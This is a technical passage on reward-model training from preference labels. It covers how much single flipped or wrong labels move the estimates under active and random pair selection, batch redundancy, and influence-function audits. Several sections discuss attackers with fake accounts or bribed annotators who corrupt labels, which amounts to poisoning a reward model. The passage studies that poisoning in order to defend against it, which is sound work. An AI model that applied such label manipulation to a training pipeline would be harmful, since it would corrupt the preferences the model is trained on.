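Some implementations leave p out of H. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in doing this for its Bayesian linear layer, because the weights p(1 − p) change whenever θ changes and recalculating the whole sum after every active round takes a lot of computation. Each label then contributes xxᵀ instead of p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Apart from regularisation, this overstates the information from a tie by a factor of 4 and from a pair with p = 0.99 by a factor of 101. Directions covered only by lopsided pairs therefore look much better measured than they are, and a flipped label there will move the estimate much further than the calculation predicts.

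### Checks on random pairs and predicted ties

A reliability curve plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities. The team should draw the pairs for this curve at random from the pool and keep their labels out of training, because pairs chosen by an entropy selector cover only the middle of the curve. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a related warning from Bramley, in education research, that adaptive pairing in comparative judgement artificially inflates reliability scores.

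The order of the responses also matters because many datasets always store the winner in the same position. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for instance, always puts the preferred item second, so every label is 1 and its reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range. *RewardUQ* instead includes each pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

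To estimate the scale error c, the team can fit a logistic regression of the random pairs' labels on the model's margins, with no intercept. The slope estimates 1/c, so a slope of 0.5 means the margins are twice as large as they should be. If the random labels carry an average of 0.2 units of information about the scale, roughly that of a pair with p = 0.75 or 0.99, 500 of them give a standard error of about 10% of the slope.

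Random pairs can also help during training. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their Bayesian model converges under adaptive selection. They meet the proof's conditions with ε-greedy exploration, which chooses a random pair with a small probability ε. Random pairs supply the lopsided comparisons that set the scale, but they also expose those comparisons to an attacker. A few hundred random pairs are safer than a handful because each has less influence on the scale.

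A reliability curve of this kind cannot identify mistaken ties, because when each pair appears in both orders, a bin centred on 1/2 has an observed frequency of exactly 1/2, whatever annotators think of the individual pairs. To find mistaken ties, the team needs repeated labels. Two independent annotators agree half the time on a true tie, but 82% of the time on a pair with p* = 0.9.

Suppose the team sends 200 predicted ties to two annotators each, and the annotators agree on 60% of them. If the sample contains only true ties and pairs on which annotators would split 90 to 10, about 31% of the predicted ties are mistaken. The agreement rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the estimate is rough, but it requires only 400 labels.

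Identifying which pairs are mistaken takes more labels per pair. With ten labels, a true tie splits 8–2 or more unevenly 11% of the time, while the favoured response in a pair with p* = 0.9 gets at least eight votes 93% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate ten annotations for each of 5,000 prompts, because most existing datasets have too few labels per item to estimate probabilities reliably. Repeated labels from a language model measure the variation in that model's answers, so checking p* for people requires different people to judge the same pair.

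Sorting the repeated labels by reported margin variance, s, also tests the uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are right, agreement on predicted ties should rise from about 50% at s = 0.04 to 70% at s = 4. If agreement is already 70% at s = 0.04, that would suggest that the ensemble members share an error. If it is still 50% at s = 4, that could mean that the reported variance is too high or that the annotators are guessing. Adding some pairs with obvious answers would distinguish these two explanations, because annotators who are guessing will disagree on those too.

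## Accounting for the number of labels and the batch size

A label's influence depends on how many other labels measure the same direction. Reversing one of 500 labels that help estimate how much people value brevity hardly matters, but reversing one of only three can change the answer. The flip shift H⁻¹x includes this effect because H sums over the whole dataset. A team therefore can't judge a selector's exposure to wrong labels without also deciding how many labels it will collect.

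### The leverage sum

A labelled pair's leverage is p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x, its share of the fitted information. Without regularisation, H is exactly the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the labelled pairs. The number xᵀH⁻¹x equals the trace of H⁻¹xxᵀ, so adding up the leverages gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ = trace(H⁻¹H) = d,

where d is the number of reward parameters. A quadratic penalty supplies some of the information itself, and the leverages then sum to less than d.

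With N labels and d parameters, the average leverage is therefore d/N for every selector. A reward model with 64 weights in its last layer and 10,000 labels has an average leverage of 0.0064, whether the team chose the pairs at random or by closeness to a tie. To first order, leverage is the change in a pair's own predicted preference when someone flips its label. Choosing different pairs can increase this change for some labels and reduce it for others, but only more labels or fewer parameters will lower the average.

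The average leverage is fixed at d/N, so the largest leverage can't be lower than that. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020) uses this step in explaining the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. In an ideal D-optimal dataset, the largest leverage equals d/N, so every label has that leverage. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes the same result as an equivalence between learning the parameters well and keeping the worst prediction variance low. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) extends the equality to annotators who choose among more than two options.

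So a perfect information-gain selector would spread leverage as evenly as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that active selection concentrates influence in a few labels. Real selectors only approximate this design, because their pool is limited and their predictions are uncertain. Labels with equal leverage can still have different flip shifts, as in the earlier example of the three chatbots.

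### A hundred ties among a thousand labels

Suppose a team knows every reward parameter except θ, the one for politeness. It has 1,000 labelled pairs, and in each of them the first response is one unit more polite than the second. In 100 pairs, the other qualities cancel the effect of politeness and p is 0.5. In the other 900, they strongly favour the first response and p is 0.99. (These known qualities are necessary to the example. If politeness were the only difference, a linear model would predict the same p for all 1,000 pairs.)

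| | 100 ties | 900 lopsided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Information per label | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Total information | 25 | 8.91 |
| Share of the information | 74% | 26% |
| Leverage per label | 0.0074 | 0.0003 |
| Shift in θ from one flip | 0.0295 | 0.0295 |

Near-ties make up a tenth of the 1,000 labels and provide 74% of the information about θ. But flipping any one label, near-tie or not, shifts θ by about the same amount, 1/33.91 or 0.0295, where 33.91 is the total information. Flipping a near-tie does have a larger effect on that pair's own predicted preference, which changes by 0.74 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points for a lopsided pair.

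If the team keeps only the 100 ties, the total information falls to 25 and each flip shifts θ by 0.04, an increase of 36%. The shift grows because the team has discarded 900 labels that supplied a quarter of the information. The ties themselves haven't changed, so the increase isn't evidence that near ties are more sensitive.

If the team had used those 900 labels on more ties instead, the total information would be 250 and each flip would shift θ by only 0.004. This dataset and the smaller one both consist entirely of ties and differ only in the number of labels. Compared with the mixed dataset, a flip does more damage in the smaller one and much less in the larger one.

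### Active and random selection compared

For a fairer comparison, suppose an active selector finds pairs with an average outcome variance of 0.25, while random pairs from the same pool average 0.10. Every pair again differs by one unit on the unknown feature. A flip then shifts θ by 1/(n × v), where n is the number of labels and v is the average outcome variance.

The comparison can use either the same number of labels or the same precision of θ, and either the same number or the same share of flipped labels. The table uses ten flips where the number is the same and 1% of the labels where the share is the same, and assumes all the flips push θ in the same direction.

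| Held equal | Labels, active and random | Flips, active and random | Total shift, active | Total shift, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label count, number of flips | 1,000 and 1,000 | 10 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Label count, share of flips | 1,000 and 1,000 | 10 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Precision, number of flips | 400 and 1,000 | 10 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision, share of flips | 400 and 1,000 | 4 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

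The flips do not move θ further in the actively collected dataset in any of these comparisons. With equal label counts, active selection produces more total information, so each flip moves θ less. With equal precision, the total information is the same, and each flip moves θ by the same amount in both datasets.

In one sense, information is more concentrated in the active labels. At equal precision, each active label holds an average of 0.25% of the information, compared with 0.1% for a random label, so a flip changes its own pair's predicted preference 2.5 times as much. It takes ten flips to move θ by one standard error in either dataset, but ten flips are 2.5% of the active labels and only 1% of the random ones. At equal label counts this difference disappears, because the average leverage is 0.1% for both.

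The source of the wrong labels determines which row applies. Someone who controls ten fake accounts that can each submit one label can flip ten labels in a dataset of any size. One bribed annotator out of twenty who share the work equally can corrupt 5% of the labels, and general carelessness also corrupts a share of them. Annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs, which reduces the advantage of active selection. In this example, the advantage disappears once the error rate on the actively chosen pairs is 2.5 times the rate on the random ones.

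Accidental reversals are also more likely to cancel out on ties. About half of them raise θ and half lower it, so ten reversals among 1,000 ties typically move θ by about 0.013 in total. If every random pair has p = 0.89 (an outcome variance of about 0.10) and the more polite response is always the favourite, 89% of the reversals go against the more polite response, and ten of them lower θ by about 0.08 on average.

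The claim about active selection holds in a case missing from the table. An information-gain selector selects for long feature differences as well as uncertain outcomes. If its ties differ by two units on the unknown feature instead of one, each label provides four times the information, and 100 of them match the precision of 1,000 random labels. A flip then shifts θ by 2/100, or 0.02, which is twice the shift from a flip in the random dataset, and five flips are enough to move θ by one standard error. The larger shift comes from the length of x, because the one-unit ties had the same outcome variance and a flip on one of them had no more effect than a flip on a random pair.

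How much annotation a team saves has to be measured. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports results comparable to or better than those of static baselines with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. A fixed number of flips would be six times as large a share of that smaller dataset. The saving came from the paper's two new selectors, which look for large predicted gaps in quality rather than near ties. One draws two random samples from the plausible rewards and picks the best response under the first and the worst under the second. The other picks the pair in which one response has the highest probability of beating the other under optimistic assumptions. The labels came from a large language model, and the paper measured performance on benchmarks, which may not track the precision of θ. Zhao and Jun describe the link between a reward model's performance and that of the language model trained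 on it as an open question.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, found that active selection brought little or no gain in win rate over random selection at the same labelling budget. The paper tested online DPO, in which the language model generates new responses as it trains and a judge labels them. It used four language models of up to seven billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long with active selection. If these results are typical, a team can't use active selection to cut its label count without losing performance, and the rows with equal label counts are the relevant ones.

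Active selection did prevent some failures. With Gemma-2B on a harmlessness task and a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. Active selection hardly changed average accuracy. Oh and colleagues' selector first takes the prompts with the most uncertain responses and then the pairs with the largest reward gap, so this isn't a test of near ties either.

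### Near-duplicates in a query batch

So far, all the labels have measured the same direction. A selector can fill a query batch with pairs that all measure one direction or with pairs that measure different ones, and this choice greatly affects how much each label matters.

Take a tie with a margin variance of s = 4 and suppose the batch contains k near-duplicates of it. Each label adds the same information along the same direction, so after labelling the margin variance is

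s/(1 + k·p(1 − p)·s).

To first order, one flip also moves the margin by this amount. If the k pairs instead lie in unrelated directions, meaning that a label on one pair provides no information about the margin of another, each flip moves its own pair's margin as far as it would in a batch of one. The table also gives the joint information gain from the whole batch.

| Batch size k | Shift from one flip, near-duplicates | Shift from one flip, unrelated pairs | Joint gain, near-duplicates (nats) | Joint gain, unrelated pairs (nats) |
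|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 1.52 | 6.93 |

The exact shift for a single tie is 2.09, so the approximation is good enough here. A varied batch of 20 provides more than four times as much information as a batch of 20 near-duplicates, but each of its labels is about ten times as influential.

The sum of the leverages explains this trade-off. The near-duplicates all measure one direction, so their leverages add up to at most 1, and each is about 0.05. The unrelated pairs measure 20 directions, and each label has a leverage of 0.5. The other half of the weight on each margin comes from whatever determined that margin before the batch.

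Near-duplicates limit the effect of a flipped label much less when the pairs are lopsided. Suppose 20 copies of a pair start with p = 0.99 and s = 4, and annotators choose the favourite every time. Fitting the margin exactly gives 5.09. Reversing one label lowers it to 3.34. This shift of 1.75 is about nine times the shift for a batch of 20 ties. The 19 correct labels do little to reduce it because each adds so little curvature.

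Redundancy also helps only when errors are independent. If one annotator labels all 20 near-duplicate ties and gives the same wrong answer for each, the margin moves from 0 to 3.18 in the exact fit, compared with 1.04 for one wrong label. Someone who misreads one pair may well misread its near-copies in the same way, so a team that relies on redundancy should send similar pairs to different annotators.

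### Why top-k selection collects near-duplicates

The simplest way to fill a batch is to score every candidate separately and take the k highest. Near-duplicates have nearly the same features, so their p, s and scores are nearly the same too. If one is at the top of the list, the others are just behind it. Labelling the first would lower the value of the rest, but the selector doesn't recalculate scores until the whole batch has been labelled.

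Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) describe this as double counting in *BatchBALD*. Top-k BALD adds up the information that each label would provide on its own, so information that two labels share goes into the total twice. For the 20 near-duplicates in the table above, it would give a total of 6.93 nats instead of 1.52. BatchBALD scores a batch by the mutual information between the parameters and all the batch's labels together.

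Searching every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD builds one greedily. For a linear reward, the equivalent D-optimal procedure is easy to write down:

1. Score every candidate by its information gain and choose the highest.
2. Add the chosen pair's p(1 − p)xxᵀ to H.
3. Rescore the remaining candidates with the new H, and repeat until the batch is full.

The second step needs no label because Fisher information doesn't depend on the annotator's answer. After the selector chooses the tie with s = 4, the margin variance of a near-duplicate falls from 4 to 2, and its gain falls from 0.35 to 0.20 nats. Any pair in an unrelated direction with a gain above 0.20 nats now ranks above the near-duplicate. The joint score has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, so the greedy batch is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

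Kirsch and colleagues compared top-k BALD with BatchBALD on handwritten digits. They copied every training image twice, added slight noise so that the copies weren't identical, and selected ten images at a time with each method. Top-k BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD handled the copies. On the original digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and top-k BALD needed 120. As the batch size grew from 1 to 40, top-k BALD got much worse and BatchBALD only slightly worse. These results are for image classification, and preference pools may contain more or fewer near-duplicates than a set of digits.

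A selector that uses Fisher information can still choose redundant examples. Kirsch and Gal point out that scores based on the trace of the information matrix ignore redundancy, because the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces. The determinant accounts for redundancy, but joint scores can be slow to calculate. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) therefore proposes a faster approximation to BatchBALD for large batches.

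Even when a score is defined for a whole batch, an approximate search can select near-duplicates together. Shen and colleagues define their D-optimal score this way, then approximate the search by giving every candidate pair a weight and calculating how fast the determinant changes with each weight when all the candidates are included. They keep the pairs with the largest rates. In the plain version of the rule, a pair's rate is proportional to p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹x, where M is the information matrix of the entire pool. Near-duplicates lower one another's rates because they all contribute to M. But the rates stay fixed while the batch fills up, so a group of near-duplicates tends to enter or stay out together.

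### The effect of batch size on reward models

Retraining after every label would avoid redundancy within a batch, and smaller batches reduce it. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*, provides the most direct evidence on batch size for reward models. It compares eight selectors: plain and past-aware D-optimal design, entropy, maximum difference, the determinant rule that ignores p, a coreset method, BatchBALD and random selection. The coreset method looks for a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.

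Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, and existing reward models supplied the labels. The reward model being trained was a small network that took embeddings of the prompt and response as input, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. The team tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

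They evaluated each reward model on 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses per prompt. They measured how closely the model's ranking of the responses matched the reference reward model's ranking, and the reference reward of the response that the trained model ranked first. Both D-optimal rules generally beat the other selectors, including the entropy selector, on these measures. Doubling the number of prompts drawn in each round or the width of the network made little difference.

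Smaller batches improved both D-optimal rules on all three language models and made training more stable. The other selectors showed no clear trend. These results only partly fit the argument about redundancy, because an entropy selector scores every pair separately and so should suffer from near-duplicates in large batches at least as much as D-optimal design does.

Redundancy may explain only part of the gain, because smaller batches also gave the selectors more candidates to choose from and more recent predictions. Each round drew 500 new prompts, so collecting 1,000 labels in batches of 125 involved 4,000 prompt draws, compared with 500 for a single batch of 1,000. To separate the effects of more candidates and more recent predictions, a team could fix the pool in advance and vary only how often it retrains.

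Comparing responses to different prompts helped every selector, and the entropy selector most, possibly because a near tie between responses to unrelated prompts usually has a longer feature difference than one between two answers to the same prompt. Entropy selection doesn't account for the length of the feature difference, so it benefits when the pool contains longer ones.

All these experiments measured efficiency, meaning how good the reward model was after a given number of labels. Shen and colleagues didn't flip any labels to see how far the estimates would move, so their results can't show whether smaller batches make a dataset more or less robust to wrong labels. Either seems possible from the arithmetic, because a less redundant dataset has more information in total but fewer labels supporting each answer.

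### Early labels and later queries

A flip damages the current model most when there are few labels. The network in those experiments had 64 units in each hidden layer, so the average leverage could be as high as 64/125, or 0.51, after a first batch of 125 labels, but at most 0.0064 after 10,000 labels. Once the dataset is complete, though, the order of the labels does not affect the fit, so the first and last labels have the same flip shift if their feature differences are the same.

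An early flip can still have a lasting effect in active collection, because it distorts the model used to choose the next pairs. Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for years in computerised adaptive tests, which estimate a person's ability after each answer and use the estimate to choose the next question. In the simplest model, the probability of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty), which is a Bradley–Terry comparison between the person and the question.

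Suppose a person has an ability of 2, and the test starts from a prior with mean 0 and variance 4. The first two questions have a difficulty of 0. The person would normally get both right but slips on both, and the estimate drops to about −1.5. Under that estimate, questions with a difficulty of −1.5 are near ties, although the person would answer 97% of them correctly. The table shows the exact estimate after 20 more questions at that difficulty, all answered correctly, and after 20 questions that match the person's true ability, half of them answered correctly.

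| Next 20 questions | Estimate with both slips | Estimate without slips | Effect of the slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty −1.5, 20 correct | 0.91 | 2.35 | 1.4 |
| Difficulty 2, 10 correct | 1.58 | 1.95 | 0.4 |

The same two mistakes do almost four times as much damage if the test follows them with easy questions. At an ability of 2, an easy question provides about a ninth as much information as a well-matched one, so 20 correct answers can't outweigh the two mistakes. A real test would raise the difficulty as the estimate recovered, so the harm would be smaller than in this example.

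Chang and Ying (2008), in *To Weight or Not to Weight?*, derive this effect for three standard logistic models of testing. When a person gets a few early questions wrong, a rule that maximises information tends to choose easy questions that discriminate sharply between ability levels. Correct answers to these do little to raise the ability estimate again unless the test is long enough or can be extended. They conclude that the algorithm needs some form of weighting to reduce the influence of the first answers.

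Even a fairly long test may not correct for early mistakes. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes by able students could still cause considerable underestimation after 45 questions, whereas lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias. They reduced the problem by using a model in which even an extremely able person has a small chance of answering wrongly, as *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* explains. Combined with a less informative prior, this model let the estimate rise faster after a bad start.

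Reward models have many parameters and their annotators don't answer a fixed set of questions, so these findings carry over only by analogy. But the same mechanism appears in an entropy selector. In the example with one unknown and a prior variance of 4, a flipped label on a tie leaves the pair with p = 0.26 or 0.74. Near-duplicates of that pair now look less uncertain than other candidates, so the selector may not return to them, in which case the error stays in the model. An information-gain selector is less exposed because the flip affects its scores mainly through p, and a large margin variance can still lead it back to a poorly measured direction.

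Capping a reward model's predicted preference, at 98% for example, would reduce the influence of a label that contradicts a confident prediction, just as the allowance for slips does in testing. The team could also pay for a second, independent label on each of the first 125 pairs. This would add little to the cost of a 10,000-label dataset, and a disagreement on a pair that should be easy would reveal a likely flip before the selector had used that label to choose hundreds of other pairs.

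## Checking the calculation by flipping labels and retraining

A team can test the predicted flip shift, H⁻¹x, by reversing a recorded label, retraining the reward model and measuring how far the estimate moves. Koh and Liang ran a similar test with logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, removing training examples instead of flipping labels, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes after retraining. Neural reward models fit the formula's assumptions less well than logistic regression does, so a team should check the formula on its own model before using it to decide which labels need a second annotator.

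### Matching pairs on margin variance

Comparing near ties with lopsided pairs is misleading unless the two groups have the same margin variance. Suppose a flip moves a pair's margin by its margin variance, whatever the value of p. Suppose also that 80% of the near ties have a margin variance of 0.20 and the rest have 0.02, while 20% of the lopsided pairs have 0.20 and the rest have 0.02. The average flip then moves the margin by 0.164 for a near tie and 0.056 for a lopsided pair, so near ties look about three times as sensitive even though p has no effect.

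The bias can also go in the opposite direction. An information-gain selector chooses a pair with p = 0.99 over a tie only if the pair's margin variance is more than about 25 times the tie's. In that selector's dataset, an unmatched comparison would therefore make lopsided pairs look far more sensitive than ties.

The team should match pairs on the values they had before their labels arrived, because a label changes both the margin and the margin variance of its own pair. With a linear reward, two formulas recover the earlier values approximately, without refitting:

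s₀ = s/(1 − h)

m = z − s₀(y − p)

Here z, p, s and the leverage h come from the fitted model, and m and s₀ are the margin and margin variance without the pair's own label. In the one-unknown example, a tie with a prior variance of 4 and a label of 1 ends up with p = 0.74 and a margin variance of 2.26. The formulas recover the original margin of 0 and variance of 4 from these values.

This correction may not be enough for a neural network that has gone through the dataset several times. Such a network can memorise the labels, and its predictions then strongly favour the recorded label for almost every pair. The team can instead split the data into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

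Three bands of p and three bands of s₀ give nine groups, and 20 pairs from each make an audit of 180 flips. Some groups may be empty, since an entropy selector rarely collects a pair with p = 0.99. The team would then need to label some random pairs before it could compare near-ties with clear-cut pairs.

The table gives the exact one-unknown results for pairs with a margin variance of 0.2 before labelling.

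| Predicted preference before labelling | Change in margin from a flip | Change in predicted preference from a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 0.196 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.200 | 0.002 |

If retraining moved the margins of near ties in this group by 0.4 and those of lopsided pairs by 0.2, near ties would be more sensitive in that model even when influence is measured as the shift in margin.

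### Reversing one label at a time

The audit itself is simple:

1. Train the model on the recorded labels. Save the margins of the labelled pairs and of a fixed set of test pairs, along with the responses the model selects for a set of typical prompts.
2. Reverse one label and retrain, with the same starting weights, data order, penalty and stopping rule.
3. Record the change in the pair's own margin and predicted preference, in the test margins and in the selected responses. Note whether any ranking reversed.
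4. Restore the label and repeat with the next pair.
5. Divide each observed change by the predicted one, and average these ratios within each group.

Ratios near 1 in every group support the formula. If the ratio is 0.5 everywhere, the model responds half as strongly as predicted, but the comparison between near ties and lopsided pairs still holds. A ratio that rises as p approaches 1/2 would be evidence that the formula understates the effect of flipping a near tie's label.

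*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) checks influence estimates under conditions that satisfy the convexity assumptions, then examines the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate such estimates. Correlation between predicted and observed changes would be a poor metric for this audit, because it can be perfect even when every prediction is twice the observed change. It can also be close to zero within a matched group when every prediction is right, because the predictions are nearly equal and the observed changes differ mainly by noise.

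The first check should retrain only the last layer, with the earlier layers frozen. With a quadratic penalty, that fit has a single solution regardless of the random seed, and starting from the old solution makes each refit quick. If there are too many parameters to invert H directly, an iterative method can estimate H⁻¹x from random samples of the training data. Koh and Liang found this accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 iterations on 55,000 images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential points.

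### Seed noise and small groups of flips

When all the layers train together, different random seeds produce different models even from the same labels. Suppose a pair's margin varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a flip should move it by 0.02. The difference in margin between two runs with unrelated seeds has a standard deviation of 0.42, so measuring the shift to within 0.005 would take about 7,200 pairs of runs.

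Using the same seed for both runs in a pair can remove much of this noise. If it reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.05, 100 pairs of runs are enough. The team can reuse the 100 unflipped runs for every label it tests. But small differences can grow during training, so sharing a seed may help less than this.

Flipping several labels at once gives a larger signal. If each of 50 flips moves the same test margin by 0.02 in the same direction, together they move it by about 1. The team has to choose labels whose predicted effects on that margin have the same sign. Otherwise the flips partly cancel, especially among near ties, and comparing the groups would measure cancellation as well as sensitivity.

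The first-order formula is also less accurate for flipping a group of labels together, especially for lopsided pairs. The table shows how reversing wins changes the margin between two responses compared in 100 votes, with no regularisation.

| Wins and losses before | Wins reversed | Predicted fall in margin | Actual fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50 and 50 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
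| 90 and 10 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.107 |
| 90 and 10 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.81 |

Ten flips in the lopsided contest move the margin less than ten times as far as one flip does, because p(1 − p) grows as the contest becomes closer. An audit that used only large groups would therefore understate how sensitive lopsided pairs are to a single flip. Trying groups of 5, 10 and 20 would show the effect per flip shrinking as the group grows.

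### Early stopping and changing features

H⁻¹x describes the distance between two finished fits, but teams often stop training a neural reward model before it reaches an optimum. Suppose training takes small gradient steps, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. If the objective is roughly quadratic, the shift in a direction with information λ reaches only

1 − e^(−λt)

of its full size. Take the earlier model with an information of 100 about one parameter and 1 about another, and let t = 0.1. A change of 1 in each gradient moves the well-measured parameter by the full 0.01. It moves the other parameter by 0.095 instead of 1, so the formula is ten times too large.

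This error affects the pairs that an information-gain selector picks, because a pair has a high margin variance when it lies in a poorly measured direction. Adding a penalty of about 1/t to H roughly corrects the error. In the example, this changes the two predictions to 0.009 and 0.09, both close to the early-stopped values. If training stops when validation accuracy peaks, a flipped label can also change the stopping time as well as the fit. Fixing the number of steps in the audit avoids this, though the team's normal procedure may behave a little differently from the audit.

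Retraining the earlier layers also changes x for every pair, including the flipped one. To measure this effect, the team can run the audit once with those layers frozen and once with every layer trainable. It should then compare margins and predictions rather than parameters, which are not comparable between seeds because two hidden units can swap positions, along with their weights, without changing any reward.

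Experiments on image classifiers suggest that these problems can be serious. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested networks from small convolutional models up to ResNet-50. Influence estimates were fairly accurate for the shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. Weight decay, a quadratic penalty on the parameters, strongly affected the accuracy of the estimates, as did the choice of test points.

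*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also found that estimates for neural networks often matched retraining poorly, but that they approximated another quantity well, the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how a trained network would change if one example's weight changed while the network stayed close to its current parameters and predictions.

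The comparison a team needs depends on how it trains its model. If it starts each round of training from the previous round's model, the local response may describe the next update well. But if it trains from scratch on the full dataset each round, it has to retrain to measure how much one wrong label matters.

### Wrong labels near the boundary

Three published experiments test questions close to this audit's, but none can replace it, because none flips single labels at different margins in a language-model preference dataset collected by an active selector.

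In a study of exposure and location, Uy examined whether wrong labels do more harm in difficult regions. The three public datasets contained tumour measurements, features of genuine and forged banknotes, and records from the MAGIC gamma-ray telescope. For each of 100 random seeds, Uy set aside a fifth of the data for testing and started a logistic regression model with 20 correct labels, then added labels in batches of five until the model had 120. Uy compared random sampling with uncertainty sampling, the classification version of an entropy selector, which picks the five examples with predictions closest to 1/2.

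Uy kept the 20 starting labels correct and added errors to later labels in two ways. One gave every later label the same chance of being wrong. The other made errors more likely on difficult examples, as scored by a separate random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. If the average difficulty were 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an overall error rate of 10% would mean 1% on the easiest examples and 31% on the hardest. The overall rates ranged from zero to 30%.

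Because uncertainty sampling collects more of the clustered errors, Uy also ran it with evenly spread errors at a higher rate. That rate matched the average share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling had collected under clustered errors in the other 99 seeds.

The performance measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The middle two columns below show its average over the whole run from 20 to 120 labels, and the last column compares models at 120 labels.

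| Dataset | Advantage of uncertainty sampling with correct labels | Extra loss of that advantage under clustered errors | Effect of clustering with the error share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569 records) | 1.77 points | 0.84 to 1.26 points at six of eight error rates | No significant effect |
| Banknotes (1,372 records) | 1.45 points | Not significant | No significant effect |
| MAGIC (19,020 records) | 1.09 points | Not significant | Less harm at two error rates |

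Uy had predicted that clustering would remain more harmful after matching. Only two of the 24 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing, and both went against the prediction. These were the reductions in harm on MAGIC, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.57 to 2.21 points at a 10% error rate and 0.95 to 2.85 points at 15%.

Such a result is consistent with the flip-shift calculation, because accidental flips cancel out more near the boundary than on easy examples. Uy's design can't show whether this happened on MAGIC. The random forest's boundary may also differ from the logistic model's, so a difficult example isn't necessarily a near tie for the model that learns from it.

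The matching equalized only the average share of errors at 120 labels, so the share could still differ in individual runs or at earlier stages. The starting labels were all correct, which ruled out errors at the point where they could most affect later queries. One study with artificial errors and no preference data is reasonable evidence against a general rule that errors near the boundary do more harm, but weak evidence about reward models.

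On the MAGIC data, whether uncertainty sampling helped also depended on the measure. With correct labels, it raised balanced accuracy at 120 labels by 1.12 points. But it lowered the share of gamma rays detected by 3.2 points when the model could wrongly accept 1% of background events, and by 9.2 points when it could accept 10%. A team should choose its measure before looking at the audit's results, because otherwise it may choose the one that gives the answer it expects.

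In a similar experiment on preference labels, the team could match the errors exactly by flipping the labels of 50 near ties in one copy of the dataset and 50 lopsided pairs with the same spread of margin variances in another. They would then retrain on each copy and compare how well the two models predict clean test labels. The difference would directly measure how much the harm depends on which kind of pair is flipped.

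### Influence scores on a language-model reward model

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Taywon Min and colleagues applied influence functions to a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. They trained it on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data after reversing some labels to imitate biased annotators. In one experiment, they took 20% of the pairs and marked the longer response as the winner in each. This reversed only 6.56% of the labels in the dataset, because the longer response had already won most of those comparisons. In another, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour responses that flatter or agree with the user.

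The team then scored each training label by its estimated effect on the loss over a validation set. For length bias, that set contained pairs in which the better response was shorter. Ranking labels by these scores to find the reversed ones gave an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label scores higher than a randomly chosen unreversed label, so guessing gives 0.5.

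Ranking labels by the entropy of the model's prediction gave only 0.59 and 0.53, so a team looking for this kind of error would gain little from checking the nearest ties. But the result doesn't measure how much damage flipping a near tie does, because a detector can miss a harmful label or find a harmless one.

The scores also depended heavily on the validation set. When the team used pairs in which the better response was longer, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.20, because labels favouring long responses appeared helpful. A validation set from a different preference dataset gave an AUC of 0.62. With well-matched data, about 50 validation pairs were enough.

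Four annotators checked some of the labels in the original dataset. For length bias, they judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. For flattery, the numbers were 55 and 33. Two of the annotators co-wrote the paper, but none of the four could see the original labels.

Min and colleagues also flipped the labels with the most harmful scores in the length-biased dataset and retrained the model. The table gives the resulting accuracy on validation pairs where the better response was shorter and on those where it was longer.

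| Training labels | Accuracy when the shorter response is better | Accuracy when the longer response is better |
|---|---|---|
| With added length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After flipping 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| After flipping 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| After flipping 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

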